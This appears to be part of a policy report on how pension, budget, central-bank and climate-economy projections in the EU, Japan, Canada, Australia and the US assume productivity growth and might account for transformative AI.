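### One productivity rate for the whole European Union

The European Commission's *2024 Ageing Report* (2023) projects what ageing will cost each member state in pensions, health care and other spending. A working group of national and Commission officials produces a new edition every three years (Moshammer and Schroth, *Ageing cost projections*, 2024), and the next is due in 2027.

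For roughly the first ten years, each country's growth depends largely on its own recent record. After that, TFP growth in every country moves gradually towards the same long-run rate, though poorer countries can grow faster for a while as they catch up. GDP growth still differs between countries at the end of the projection, mainly because some workforces shrink faster than others.

A common rate makes sense because technology crosses borders easily, especially within a single market. It would be odd to assume that Italy will always innovate more slowly than Denmark. The common rate also stops a finance ministry from making its pension system look affordable by assuming faster growth than its neighbours.

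The European Commission has lowered the common rate since the early editions, as European productivity growth kept slowing. In the 2024 edition, it projects potential GDP growth of almost 1.5 percent a year, which would roughly double the EU economy by 2070. The Commission describes this growth as much lower than in previous decades, but still warns that TFP could grow more slowly than assumed, especially in the medium term.

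The Commission also tests faster and slower TFP growth, but only by a fraction of a percentage point. If TFP grew even 0.2 points a year faster, and labour received 65 percent of income, output per hour would eventually grow about 0.3 points a year faster. After 40 years, it would be 13 percent higher than otherwise in every member state.

The convergence rule suits a technology that eventually reaches every country, but it works less well if some countries adopt AI much sooner than others. If AI added half a percentage point a year to productivity growth in Denmark for 20 years and nothing in Italy, Danish output per hour would end up about 10 percent higher than without AI, and Denmark's pensions would be easier to finance. To include such a gap, the working group would have to make an exception to the rule. It would also need national officials to agree on the size of the effect, and the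 2024 assumptions came out before both Acemoglu's estimate and the OECD's.

### Japan's four cases and its automatic benefit cuts

Japan fixes the pension contribution rate and lets benefits adjust. The government must check the scheme's finances at least every five years, looking about a century ahead. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Outline of 2024 Actuarial Valuation, Reform Options, and Pension Distribution Projections* summarises the latest check.

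A reform in 2004 introduced the automatic adjustment. Pensions normally rise with wages for new pensioners and with prices for existing ones. While the scheme is out of balance, the government subtracts an amount from that increase:

*yearly rise in pensions = growth in wages or prices − fall in the number of people insured − allowance for longer lives*

In the 2025 financial year, the wage measure rose by 2.3 percent and the adjustment subtracted 0.4 percentage points, so pensions rose by 1.9 percent. Prices had risen by 2.7 percent, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Raise Public Pension Benefits by 1.9 Pct in FY 2025* (2025), so pensions lost purchasing power. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare lists only six years in which the adjustment applied, the first in 2015. The adjustment cannot cut pensions in cash terms, so it was mostly unusable while prices and wages were flat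 or falling.

The adjustment stops once a valuation shows that the scheme will stay in balance. How long that takes depends on the economic case.

| | High growth | Transition to growth | Past 30 years | Zero growth per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth, % a year | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Real wage growth, % a year | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Fund's return above wage growth, points | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
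| Adjustment ends | 2039 | 2037 | 2057 | reserves run out in 2059 |
| Pension afterwards, % of take-home pay | 56.9 | 57.6 | 50.4 | 33–37 |

The last row compares a model couple's starting pension with the average take-home pay of working men. It was about 61 percent in 2024.

Pensioners do slightly worse relative to workers in the fastest-growing case than in the second-fastest. Faster wage growth raises contributions, but it also raises starting pensions. The scheme benefits instead when the return on its reserves exceeds wage growth, and that margin is smaller in the high-growth case. Pensioners are still better off in absolute terms because wages are higher.

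Japan's Cabinet Office uses three rates of total factor productivity growth in its medium-term projections, taken from the latest business cycle, roughly the past 40 years, and the period before deflation set in. Even the fastest case assumes only a return to earlier Japanese growth. An AI boom as large as AI specialists consider possible would push productivity growth well above all three rates.

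The automatic adjustment would also respond poorly to job losses from AI, because it depends on the number of people insured rather than on contribution revenue. Residents of Japan aged 20 to 59 must belong to the public pension system whether or not they have a job. If AI put a tenth of employees out of work, contributions would fall quickly, but the number of people insured would barely change, so the formula would cut pensions only slightly more. The next valuation would account for the lost revenue, and the adjustment would then continue for more years to make up for it.

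Critics in Japan are more worried that the projections are too optimistic. The economist Wataru Suzuki rejects the conclusion that pensions are safe for a century if the economy performs as it did over the past 30 years. In *Evaluation of the 2024 Actuarial Valuation*, Suzuki (2024) attributes about 40 percent of the favourable result to assumptions he considers questionable about investment returns, immigrants and their contributions. He calls the 1.7-point margin between returns and wage growth arbitrarily high, and he doubts that governments will keep trimming pensions until 2057. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare found that real wages had grown more slowly than the 2019 valuation assumed, which gives him some support.

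AI could make the margin that Suzuki criticises more realistic by raising profits faster than wages. The pension fund would benefit only if it owned the companies making those profits, and its income from contributions would be lower. A valuation would have to project both effects to show which was larger.

### Canada's wage assumption and its investment fund

The Canada Pension Plan covers workers outside Quebec, which has a similar plan of its own. Its projections come from the Chief Actuary, who works within the federal financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI). The latest full valuation is OSFI's *32nd Actuarial Report on the Canada Pension Plan*, completed in November 2025.

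Real wage growth affects the plan more directly than productivity does. As in US Social Security, contributions rise with wages straight away, while pensions already in payment rise only with prices. OSFI breaks real wage growth down into related components, as the US actuaries do.

Canada's finance department assumes long-run productivity growth of 0.8 percent a year, according to the Australian Treasury. Over 75 years that would make output per hour 1.8 times as high, whereas the US Trustees' central rate would make it 3.4 times as high. Canadian firms can buy much the same AI as American firms can, so a gap that wide implies that they will keep investing less or adopting new technology more slowly. They have done so for a long time, but AI could widen or narrow the difference.

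Canada's pension plan is better protected than US Social Security against a shift of income from wages to profits. The US trust funds hold only government bonds, while the Canadian plan has a large, diversified fund that includes shares in foreign companies. If AI held down wages and raised profits around the world, contributions would grow slowly but the fund could earn more. This protection is partial because contributions still pay for much of the plan's spending, and the gains might go to companies that the fund doesn't own.

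In May 2026 Canada's Chief Actuary published OSFI's *33rd Actuarial Report supplementing the Revised 32nd Actuarial Report* (2026) to show the effect of a government bill that lowers the contribution rate for the Canada Pension Plan's original, or "base", benefits. If AI later weakened wages, a future government might have to reverse the cut when workers could least afford it.

Three independent actuaries have since reviewed the 32nd report and found its methods and assumptions reasonable and in line with professional standards, according to Wealth Professional's *Independent panel backs OSFI's actuarial report on the CPP* (2026). Such a review is a good check on whether an actuary has read the available evidence fairly, but it offers less reassurance about an economy without comparable evidence yet.

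### Australia keeps its growth rate and looks to AI to reach it

AI is much more prominent in the Australian Treasury's *Intergenerational Report 2026*, published in September 2026. Its first chapter, on the "artificial intelligence (AI) revolution", is 30 pages long, while an appendix on how sensitive the projections are to economic and demographic assumptions is two pages long.

The Treasury's headline projections are conventional. It expects real GDP to grow 2 percent a year to 2065–66, down from 3 percent over the past 40 years, mainly because the population will grow more slowly and age. Income per person rises by 55 percent. The federal deficit narrows to 0.3 percent of GDP in 2036–37, then widens to 1.8 percent by the end of the projection.

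These figures are based on the assumption that output per hour will eventually grow by 1.2 percent a year. In 2022, the Australian Treasury cut the assumed rate from 1.5 percent when it switched from averaging past growth over about 30 years to averaging it over about 20. The cut lowers projected output per hour after 40 years by about 11 percent.

The shorter period leaves out the 1990s, when productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year. Annual growth was 2.4 percent in both the 1960s and the 1970s, 1.2 percent in the 1980s, 1.4 percent in the 2000s and 1.1 percent in the 2010s. The average over the six decades is 1.8 percent. An agency that used as long a period as the US actuaries do could therefore have chosen a rate 50 percent higher without mentioning AI.

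Productivity growth has recently been far below 1.2 percent. Productivity has been mostly flat for a decade and fell by 0.7 percent in 2024–25, although it rose by 1.0 percent in the year to December 2025. Mining Day's *Government's debt mountain will keep on rising under productivity rate, analysis shows* reports that the Reserve Bank of Australia expects growth of only 0.6 to 0.7 percent a year through 2028, and that the Treasury has delayed the return to 1.2 percent by four years. A 20-year average calculated today would probably be below 1.2 percent. The Treasury has still kept that rate, and AI has become an important part of its case.

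In March 2026, the Treasury described the gains from technologies such as AI as "potentially very significant, but uncertain". By September it was more confident. A Treasury paper on AI, quoted by Grattan (2026) in *Can AI fix Australia's productivity flatline?*, concludes that AI will help meet the 1.2 percent assumption but cannot do so alone. The paper also gives a faster and a slower range for long-run growth.

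| | Weak AI progress and adoption | Baseline | Strong AI progress and adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth, % a year | 0.5–0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5–2 |
| Output per hour after 40 years (today = 1) | 1.2–1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8–2.2 |
| Compared with baseline | 15–24% lower | | 13–37% higher |

The last two rows follow from the Treasury's growth rates. The slower range is the Treasury's estimate of the current underlying rate, so in its pessimistic scenario growth continues at its present pace. The faster range includes the 1.8 percent average of the past six decades, so a strong AI effect, as the Treasury defines it, would return Australia to roughly its post-1960 norm.

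### Too much AI or too little

Critics disagree about the 1.2 percent growth assumption. Switzer (2026), in *2065*, reports that economists consider it too high. In The Point's *The Government is hyping artificial intelligence*, Bill Browne argues that 1.2 percent is unremarkable growth, and strangely low for a government that expects AI to transform the economy. He counts 478 mentions of AI in the Intergenerational Report and notes that the communications minister had declared "AGI is already here" the week before.

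An unchanged growth assumption of 1.2 percent a year can implicitly include a large contribution from AI, though Browne is right that it does not describe an economy with AGI. If underlying growth is now 0.5 to 0.8 percent a year, something else has to add 0.4 to 0.7 points. CBO attributes only 0.1 points a year to AI, and the OBR's central estimate is 0.2.

Browne cites an estimate by Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, that AI could add A$26 billion to A$116 billion to GDP in ten years' time. That is about 1 to 4 percent of today's GDP of A$2.7 trillion, or roughly 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points of growth a year. Adding the upper figure to the top of the Treasury's underlying range just reaches 1.2 percent, while adding the lower figure to the bottom of the range gives about 0.6 percent.

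The Commission's estimate covers ten years and the Treasury's projection covers 40. If underlying productivity growth is 0.8 percent and AI adds 0.4 percentage points for only a decade, output per hour in 2065–66 would be about 11 percent below the baseline. Switzer's economists therefore have a reasonable case if AI provides a temporary boost, as most published estimates describe, but the assumption is much too low if AI can do most of a worker's job.

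In The Australian Financial Review's *Australia can be big winner from AI revolution* (2026), the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, compares AI with the early Industrial Revolution and notes that Britain's cotton output rose tenfold in the 40 years from 1760. That is almost 6 percent a year. In an Intergenerational Report, which also covers 40 years, Australia's whole economy only slightly more than doubles. But the comparison also supports a cautious forecast, because cotton was a small industry at first and the British economy as a whole probably grew by only about 1 percent a year then. Chalmers expects AI to reach further than past technologies because it could also raise productivity in services, including the care that an ageing population will need.

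Faster growth might improve the budget by less than the productivity figures suggest. Personal income tax raises about half of Australia's federal tax revenue, so the government depends heavily on wages keeping up with growth. In its paper, the Treasury describes the likely effects of AI on the labour market as "profound" and acknowledges they could differ from those of earlier technologies, because AI can automate skilled mental work. Where AI helps workers do their jobs better, the Treasury expects it to support wages, employment and labour's share of income.

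The Treasury's two ranges cover only productivity growth, whereas the OBR has also estimated how a falling wage share would affect tax. The Treasury's growth range of 0.5 to 2 percent is much wider than the US Trustees' 1.33 to 1.93 percent and about as wide as the OBR's 0.2 to 1.8 percent. After 40 years of 2 percent growth, Australian output per hour would be 2.2 times today's level. Growth of 5 percent, which is within the range that economists and AI specialists discuss for rapid AI progress, would raise it to seven times today's level over the same period.

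## Central banks: long-run growth, interest rates and AI

A debt projection needs an interest rate as well as a growth rate. Central banks set short-term interest rates and estimate where rates will settle in the long run, so their view of AI bears on both numbers. In March 2026 the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) raised its median estimate of long-run growth from 1.8 to 2.0 percent a year, and by September it had raised its estimate of long-run interest rates by 0.2 percentage points. These revisions are far smaller than the changes that the standard theory of interest rates implies for transformative AI.

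### Why interest rate policy needs a long-run growth rate

A central bank raises or lowers a short-term interest rate to keep inflation near a target, usually 2 percent. Most of the effect comes within two or three years, but to choose the rate, officials have to estimate potential output and the neutral interest rate, which both depend on long-run productivity growth. Neither can be observed directly. Potential output matters because inflation tends to rise when actual output exceeds it. The neutral rate is the real (after-inflation) interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy.

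In September 2026 the Fed raised its policy rate to between 3.75 and 4 percent. Prices had risen by about 3.6 percent over the previous year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), so the real policy rate was only about 0.3 percent. Fed officials put the neutral real rate at about 1.2 percent, which implies that the Fed was still stimulating the economy. If AI had raised the neutral rate to 3 percent without officials noticing, the same policy would have been far too loose.

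The Fed has been slow to recognise a change in long-run growth before. US productivity growth fell by more than half after 1973, and Fed economists took years to recognise it. Many economists think the Fed therefore overestimated potential output, kept interest rates too low and made the inflation of the 1970s worse.

John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed this problem in a May speech, *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (2026). Reuters' *Fed's Williams* (2026) quotes him as saying that it is "extraordinarily difficult" to spot structural change as it happens. People adjust their expectations of growth slowly, so the economy at first responds to a lasting acceleration as if it were temporary.

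The right interest rate could therefore fall early in an AI boom and rise later. At first, firms can produce more while households spend much as before, which holds inflation down. Once people expect the faster growth to last, they spend some of their future income early and firms invest more, which raises the neutral rate. *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet* (Schmedders, 2026) reports that Kevin Warsh stressed the first effect before he became Fed chair, arguing that AI could be a powerful disinflationary force. As chair he has raised rates, because inflation is well above target.

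### The rule linking growth and interest rates

Economists usually start from this rule:

*real interest rate = time preference + (aversion to unequal consumption × growth of consumption per person)*

Time preference is the extra return people want for waiting. The aversion term measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If it equals 1, a person who consumes 1 percent more values an extra dollar about 1 percent less. People who expect to be much richer later would rather spend some of that future income now, so they save less and borrow more. The interest rate then rises until enough of them are willing to lend.

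With time preference of 1 percent and an aversion of 1, growth of 2 percent a year gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent. An aversion of 2 would make those rates 5 and 21 percent. An aversion of 1 also leaves r minus g at one percentage point however fast the economy grows, which is bad news for anyone hoping that an AI boom would shrink public debt through that gap. (Climate economists use the same rule to discount future damage.)

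The rule is better at predicting the direction of a very large change than the level of interest rates in an ordinary year. US real rates were close to zero for much of the 2010s, although the economy grew by about 2 percent a year. Ageing populations were saving for retirement, and investors around the world wanted safe assets. Those forces can move real rates by a few percentage points, but they could hardly offset the effect of 10 percent growth if savers confidently expected it.

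### Would bond yields reveal that transformative AI is coming?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used this reasoning for forecasting. Long-term real interest rates should already be high if investors expect AI either to speed up growth greatly or to cause human extinction. Extinction risk raises rates because saving is pointless for people who will not live to spend the money. A one-in-five chance of extinction within 30 years would add about 0.7 percentage points to the 30-year real rate under the rule above.

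The argument is attractive because investors need not agree on whether AI will be good or bad. It also uses the price of government bonds, which have no direct connection to AI, whereas an AI company's share price depends on whether that company will make money. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) gives the same reason for looking at US Treasury bonds.

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first posted the argument online, real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They suggested that this was either because transformative AI was unlikely within that time or because financial markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. In the second case, investors confident in short timelines could profit by betting on higher interest rates. But the bet might take decades to pay off, and few professional investors can keep losing money for that long.

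Some critics doubt the link between growth and interest rates. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a reply published by Marginal Revolution, points out that economic growth "is not really one thing". It gives people more of the goods they already have, as well as better goods and new ones. If AI led to a treatment for ageing in 2045, a dollar might be worth more to its owner then than today. People who expected this would save more, and interest rates could fall.

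This objection is correct in principle, and it probably matters more for AI than for ordinary growth. But it applies only if the new goods are very desirable and expensive enough that savings make a difference. If AI made them cheap, people would have little reason to save for them.

Another difficulty is that the rule concerns the consumption savers expect for themselves, which may differ from average consumption when income is unevenly distributed. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme case, almost all of the extra income goes to owners of capital. Workers who expect stagnant wages or fear losing their jobs have good reason to save more, while owners of capital would expect to be richer and might save less. Even if workers save more, they might buy shares in AI companies rather than government bonds, so governments could still have to pay higher rates.

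The catastrophe half of the argument also depends on psychology. Someone who sees a 20 percent chance of extinction may keep saving as much as before, because savings matter only if humanity survives. The theory allows for survival, but assumes that people give that future less weight than they would if it were certain.

Even if the rule holds exactly, bond yields are a poor guide to outcomes that investors consider unlikely. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance that growth will run at 10 percent for the next 30 years, and otherwise expect 2 percent. With time preference of 1 percent and an aversion of 1, the 30-year real rate rises only from 3.0 to 3.3 percent. People would be so rich in a boom that a bond's payout would mean little to them, so its price today depends almost entirely on the case without a boom. At even odds, the rate would be 5.0 percent. Low yields are therefore good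 evidence that investors do not confidently expect explosive growth soon, but investors could still believe it has a 10 percent chance.

Yields have risen since Chow and colleagues first made their argument. Ten-year US government bonds yielded 5.2 percent in late September 2026. With long-run inflation expectations near 2 percent, that was a real rate of roughly 3 percent, about what the rule gives for ordinary growth.

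Heavy borrowing to build AI data centres accounts for some of the recent rise in yields, as Ma reported. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026), from the rate-setting committee's September meeting, report that yields on 2- to 10-year bonds had risen by about 0.35 percentage points since the previous meeting. Market commentators attributed part of this to the AI companies' borrowing, which competes with the government's for investors' money. They also cited geopolitical tensions and the Treasury's debt buyback programme, and the Fed's staff noted the resilient economy and expectations of further rate rises. At longer maturities, most of the increase was in real rates rather than compensation for inflation.

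The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) describes a similar mix of effects. Data centre investment pushes rates up, but weaker housing investment was offsetting it in August. Spending by consumers whose wealth has grown also pushes rates up, as do price pressures from the AI buildout. Any reduction in inflation from AI is not yet evident.

So far, AI has affected interest rates mainly through a large investment boom. The companies borrowing presumably expect high profits, which is one way expected growth raises rates in theory, but there is little sign that households expect to be several times richer. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), found that long-term bond yields typically fell around the major AI model releases of 2023 and 2024. Under the standard rule, that would mean investors came to see explosive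 growth and catastrophe as less likely. It could also mean that they expected AI to threaten jobs and people to save more as a result.

### The Fed's longer-run figures

Several times a year, Fed officials submit estimates of growth, inflation, unemployment and their own policy rate. For each, they give figures for the next few years and a "longer run" value, where they expect it to settle if there are no further shocks. The Fed suggests that this might take five or six years, so a longer-run figure from 2026 describes the early 2030s. These longer-run values are the Fed's closest equivalent to the ultimate rate in a pension projection.

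| Median estimate | December 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer-run GDP growth, % a year | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Longer-run policy rate, % | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| The same after 2% inflation (neutral real rate) | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

In the St. Louis Fed's *Longer Run FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Growth Rate* (2025), the median growth estimate stays between 1.8 and 2.0 percent from 2015 to December 2025. It did not change when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Newsquawk's *Fed holds rates; Powell focussed on inflation risks, and notes uncertainties* reports that the estimate rose in March, to what MNI's *Fed Review* (2026) calls the highest longer-run projection in a decade. Officials kept it at 2.0 percent in September, according to InfoQuest's *เฟดเพิ่มคาดการณ์ GDP สหรัฐ สู่ระดับ 2.3% ปีนี้* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *美联储点阵图：预计2026年还将再加息一次* reports that the projected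 longer-run policy rate rose in September.

An extra 0.2 points of growth would make the economy about 10 percent larger after 50 years, a bigger effect than that of CBO's 0.1-point AI adjustment. But the increase only returns the Fed's growth estimate to its early 2016 level. Jerome Powell, who was still chair in March, attributed the increase to higher expectations for productivity, according to MNI. He thought AI was not yet widespread enough to explain the productivity gains so far, though it could add to productivity later, according to KPMG's *March 2026 FOMC meeting* (2026).

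The growth and interest rate estimates both rose by 0.2 points, as the standard rule predicts when the aversion term is 1. This may be a coincidence, because each median can move if only one or two officials change their estimates. Powell also warned, according to MNI, that data centre construction might be raising the neutral rate in the short term. That effect could disappear once the data centres were finished.

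The range of longer-run growth estimates makes it very unlikely that any official who submitted one expects transformative AI, which the median alone could not rule out. The St. Louis Fed also publishes the midpoint between the highest and lowest estimates, which was 2.1 percent in both March and June 2026. For one official to have said 4 percent, another would have had to say 0.2 percent. Warsh, who is well known for his optimism about AI, did not submit projections in June or September.

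In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of Monetary Policy Today?*, the president of the St. Louis Fed refers to recent remarks on the subject by eight current and former colleagues. Most expect ordinary productivity gains that arrive slowly. Mary Daly, the president of the San Francisco Fed, sees "green shoots" in productivity and no evidence that AI will cause mass unemployment, according to investingLive's *I don't see mass unemployment or displacement from AI* (2026). Her bank's article *The AI Moment?* says nobody is sure whether generative AI will transform business. A Fed staff paper described in Gizmodo's *AI Won't Boost Human Productivity Just Yet* predicts that the productivity gains will arrive slowly, as CBO does.

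The European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank of England do not publish an equivalent longer-run growth figure. Their main forecasts extend about three years, so even a large AI effect in the 2030s would not appear in them. Their leaders do discuss AI in speeches. In April 2025, ECB president Christine Lagarde cited ECB estimates that between 23 and 29 percent of European workers are highly exposed to AI. Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey has said AI is probably the next general-purpose technology, and he warned in December 2025 that it was likely to displace workers, as the Industrial Revolution did.

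### The Dallas Fed's singularity chart

One Fed publication does show growth far outside past experience. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a 2025 Dallas Fed article by Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr, plots US GDP per person from 1870 to 2024, followed by four possible paths to 2050.

| Path to 2050 | What happens to GDP per person |
|---|---|
| Historical trend | grows 1.9% a year |
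| Modest AI boost | grows an extra 0.3 points a year for ten years |
| Benign singularity | shoots upwards as machines learn to produce everything |
| Extinction | falls to zero |

The technological singularity is the idea that AI will surpass human intelligence and then change the world rapidly and unpredictably. This could end scarcity, or machines could turn on people and wipe them out. Wynne and Derr note that scientists in the field take the risk of extinction seriously enough to call for guidelines.

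They attach no probabilities to the two extremes, but write that there is "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either. They consider the modest boost more reasonable. It would leave GDP per person in 2050 about 3 percent above the historical trend, a difference of a few thousand dollars. The 0.3 points come from the bottom of a range estimated by Goldman Sachs economists, whose median was 1.5 points a year. Ten years at that median would leave GDP per person about 16 percent above trend, so the article's own source supports a considerably higher path than the one it recommends.

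According to Moneywise, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark shared the chart, the Financial Times cited it and Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank built a client note around it. The chart comes from a research article and is not a Fed forecast, though readers could easily mistake it for one. The article carries the usual disclaimer that the views are those of its authors and not of the Dallas Fed or the Federal Reserve System. Fed officials did not vote on the chart, and none of its paths feeds into their published projections.

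Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, objects that the two extreme lines do not come from a model, a regression or "even a spreadsheet". That is fair, and Wynne and Derr themselves label the lines hypothetical. The lines are useful for showing how far some ideas about AI depart from 150 years of steady growth, but a budget office could not use them. It would need interest rates, wages and employment as well as output, and a path that rises almost vertically leaves no years in which to calculate them. Wynne and Derr's article also omits the growth rates of 4 to 15 percent that economists and AI specialists discuss, which fall between its modest path and the singularity.

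### AI in stress tests and official scenarios

Central banks and other supervisors also use scenarios to check whether banks could survive a crisis. In a stress test, the supervisor writes a path for output, unemployment, interest rates and asset prices over several years, then estimates each bank's losses. The path is meant to be severe but plausible, so it need not be likely.

The main bank stress tests of 2025 and 2026 include deep recessions, but they do not appear to include rapid growth or large job losses caused by AI. The Fed's severe scenario for 2026 takes US unemployment to 10 percent. In the Bank of England's 2025 test, British unemployment rises to 8.5 percent and output falls by 5 percent. The European Union's 2025 test also assumes a severe recession.

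Share prices fall by about half in the Fed's tests, so the tests would cover a crash in AI shares whatever its cause. Financial authorities discuss this AI risk more than any other. In October 2025, for example, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that share prices of technology companies focused on AI looked stretched and could drop if investors became less optimistic. That warning is about AI disappointing investors, whereas transformative AI would expose banks to different losses.

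Korinek and colleagues' extreme case combines unemployment near 12 percent with a boom in output. The Fed's scenario has unemployment nearly that high, but the economy shrinks and short-term interest rates fall almost to zero. Lower rates usually cushion a bank's losses by raising the value of its bonds and making loans easier to repay. An AI boom could raise rates instead, so a bank might lose money on its long-term bonds while office workers fell behind on their mortgages. The Bank of England's test is closer to an AI boom in that its policy rate rises to 8 percent, but the cause is high inflation, and output still falls.

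Michael Barr, a Fed governor, came closer to a transformative scenario in two speeches in 2025. He contrasted gradual progress in AI with a transformation of the economy, and discussed how each might affect workers and the financial system. He described these hypothetical scenarios in words, without giving paths for output, employment and interest rates that a bank or budget office could put into a model.

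Central banks already use numerical scenarios spanning decades to study climate risk. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors, publishes such scenarios, and the Bank of England used a 30-year horizon in its 2021 climate test of banks and insurers. A comparable exercise for AI would need to assume a path for the technology and its effects on jobs and wages, but would not need to forecast which path was most likely. Those assumptions would be harder to agree on than a path for carbon emissions.

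## Climate-economy models: growth assumptions to 2100 and beyond

Economists who estimate the cost of climate change need growth assumptions that extend further into the future than any pension scheme's, because carbon dioxide emitted today will still be warming the planet in 2300. Most assume that average world income will grow by 1 to 3 percent a year. In August 2026, three economists added an AI boom to one of the best-known models and found that the boom could raise or lower the estimated harm from a tonne of carbon emitted today, depending on climate policy.

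### How income affects the cost of a tonne of carbon

Climate-economy models are also called integrated assessment models. The most popular is DICE, developed by the economist William Nordhaus. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), it combines a neoclassical growth model with a simplified climate system. CBO's and the OBR's models also belong to the neoclassical growth family.

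Modellers derive emissions from projections of population and GDP, and warming from emissions. They then put a money value on each year's damage and discount the total to a present value. To find the social cost of carbon, which is the harm done by one more tonne of emissions, they run the model again with a small extra pulse of emissions and divide the added damage by the number of tonnes. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) describes how US agencies used the result for more than a decade to justify vehicle and power plant rules. In 2021 the official figure was $51 a tonne, so a rule that avoided a million tonnes counted as a benefit of $51 million.

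Income growth affects three of these steps. A larger economy emits more unless carbon per dollar of output falls as fast as output grows. Richer people also have more to lose. In *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022), the value placed on avoiding a death from heat rises one for one with income. Farming is an exception, since its share of the economy shrinks as countries get richer. Finally, under the rule linking growth and interest rates, people who expect to be richer should put a lower value today on a dollar lost in the future.

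### The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways

Much climate research takes its growth figures from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines about the world up to 2100. Researchers developed them for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. According to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, all five pathways leave out climate policy, which researchers can add. The table's last two columns give Rennert and colleagues' illustrative estimates of the social cost of carbon, in dollars per tonne, at two constant discount rates.

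| Pathway | Storyline | At 3% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | sustainable development | 51 | 127 |
| SSP2 | current trends continue | 67 | 197 |
| SSP3 | rivalry between regions, slowest growth | 43 | 118 |
| SSP4 | widening inequality | | |
| SSP5 | fossil-fuelled development, fastest growth | 188 | 726 |

The growth figures come from a convergence method. Dellink applies it to more than 175 countries in *Long-term economic growth and environmental pressure*, using projections of population, education, employment, capital, total factor productivity, and oil and gas. The most advanced economies grow as fast as technology allows, while the others grow faster by closing part of the gap each year. If a country has a quarter of the leader's productivity and closes 2 percent of the gap (measured in logarithms) each year, its productivity at first grows nearly 3 percentage points a year faster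 than the leader's and reaches 60 percent of the leader's level after 50 years.

A storyline therefore needs two main assumptions about productivity: how fast the technological frontier advances and how fast other countries catch up. In the original SSP5, average world income rises about fourteenfold between 2010 and 2100, or roughly 3 percent a year. Much of this growth is catch-up, so the leading economies grow considerably more slowly. Transformative AI would speed up the frontier itself. Growth in SSP5 is far below the 5 to 15 percent that economists and AI specialists discuss for advanced economies.

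Critics have mostly objected that the pathways are too smooth. *On growth projections in the shared socioeconomic pathways* (2019) points out that steady convergence without major disruptions does not match the history of developing countries. AI could be such a disruption. It might give poor countries cheap expertise, or remove the cheap-labour advantage that earlier countries used to industrialise.

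Crespo Cuaresma (2024) reports that the latest update, from 2023, lowered average income per person across all the scenarios. New population projections show slower progress in education, productivity gains are smaller and arrive later, and poor countries catch up more slowly. The OECD also revised its version, and the changes include new price data, a revised economic model and new population figures (Dellink 2024). Crespo Cuaresma's main reasons concern education and convergence, so the lower figures do not reflect a judgement about AI, but anyone who uses them assumes slower growth than before.

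The SSPs also have no assigned probabilities, and their developers warn against treating them as a probability range. This is a serious problem for a government that needs a single social cost of carbon. At a 2 percent discount rate, SSP5 gives a cost more than six times as high as SSP3, so an average across the SSPs depends mainly on the probability assigned to SSP5.

### Growth to 2300 in the US social cost of carbon

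A US government working group extended its scenarios beyond 2100 by assuming growth would fall in a straight line to zero in 2300. In 2017 the National Academies criticised the group for not justifying this assumption and recommended combining statistical methods with expert judgement. Resources for the Future (RFF), a research institute in Washington, produced projections this way, and the US Environmental Protection Agency used them in its 2023 estimates of the social cost of carbon. President Trump disbanded the working group in January 2025.

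The statistical part is a model by the economists Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson, fitted to income per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. In the model, the rich countries share a common growth path, and each country drifts above or below it, partly in step with similar countries. The model then generates 2,000 equally likely sets of country paths up to 2300. The range is wide, and some paths have average growth above 5 percent a year for the whole period, which would raise average income above $10 billion per person by 2300.

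Rennert and colleagues trimmed the most extreme growth paths to stay within the fastest and slowest rates that any country had sustained over each length of time. The fastest rate over 50 years was 7 percent a year, in Equatorial Guinea between 1958 and 2008, so the projections exclude 50 years of growth at 10 percent. The limits affect less than 1 percent of the values in each tail. They are sensible over three centuries but harder to defend for the next 50 years, because a lack of precedent is weak evidence about a technology that could replace human labour.

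The team also interviewed ten specialists in economic growth in 2019 and 2020, including Acemoglu, Brynjolfsson, Gordon and Charles Jones, who have since taken quite different positions on AI. Each expert estimated income per person in the OECD countries in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300, giving a median and the 1st, 5th, 95th and 99th percentiles. The experts also answered eleven questions with known answers, one of them about the average error in CBO's five-year growth forecasts. The team gave more weight to those who had judged their own uncertainty well.

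The team kept the statistical model's paths but changed their probabilities to match a blend of the model's and the experts' forecasts. The experts' forecasts get no weight in 2030, about 40 percent in 2100 and full weight from 2200. Most of the experts expected growth below the average of the past hundred years, so their forecasts lower the projections.

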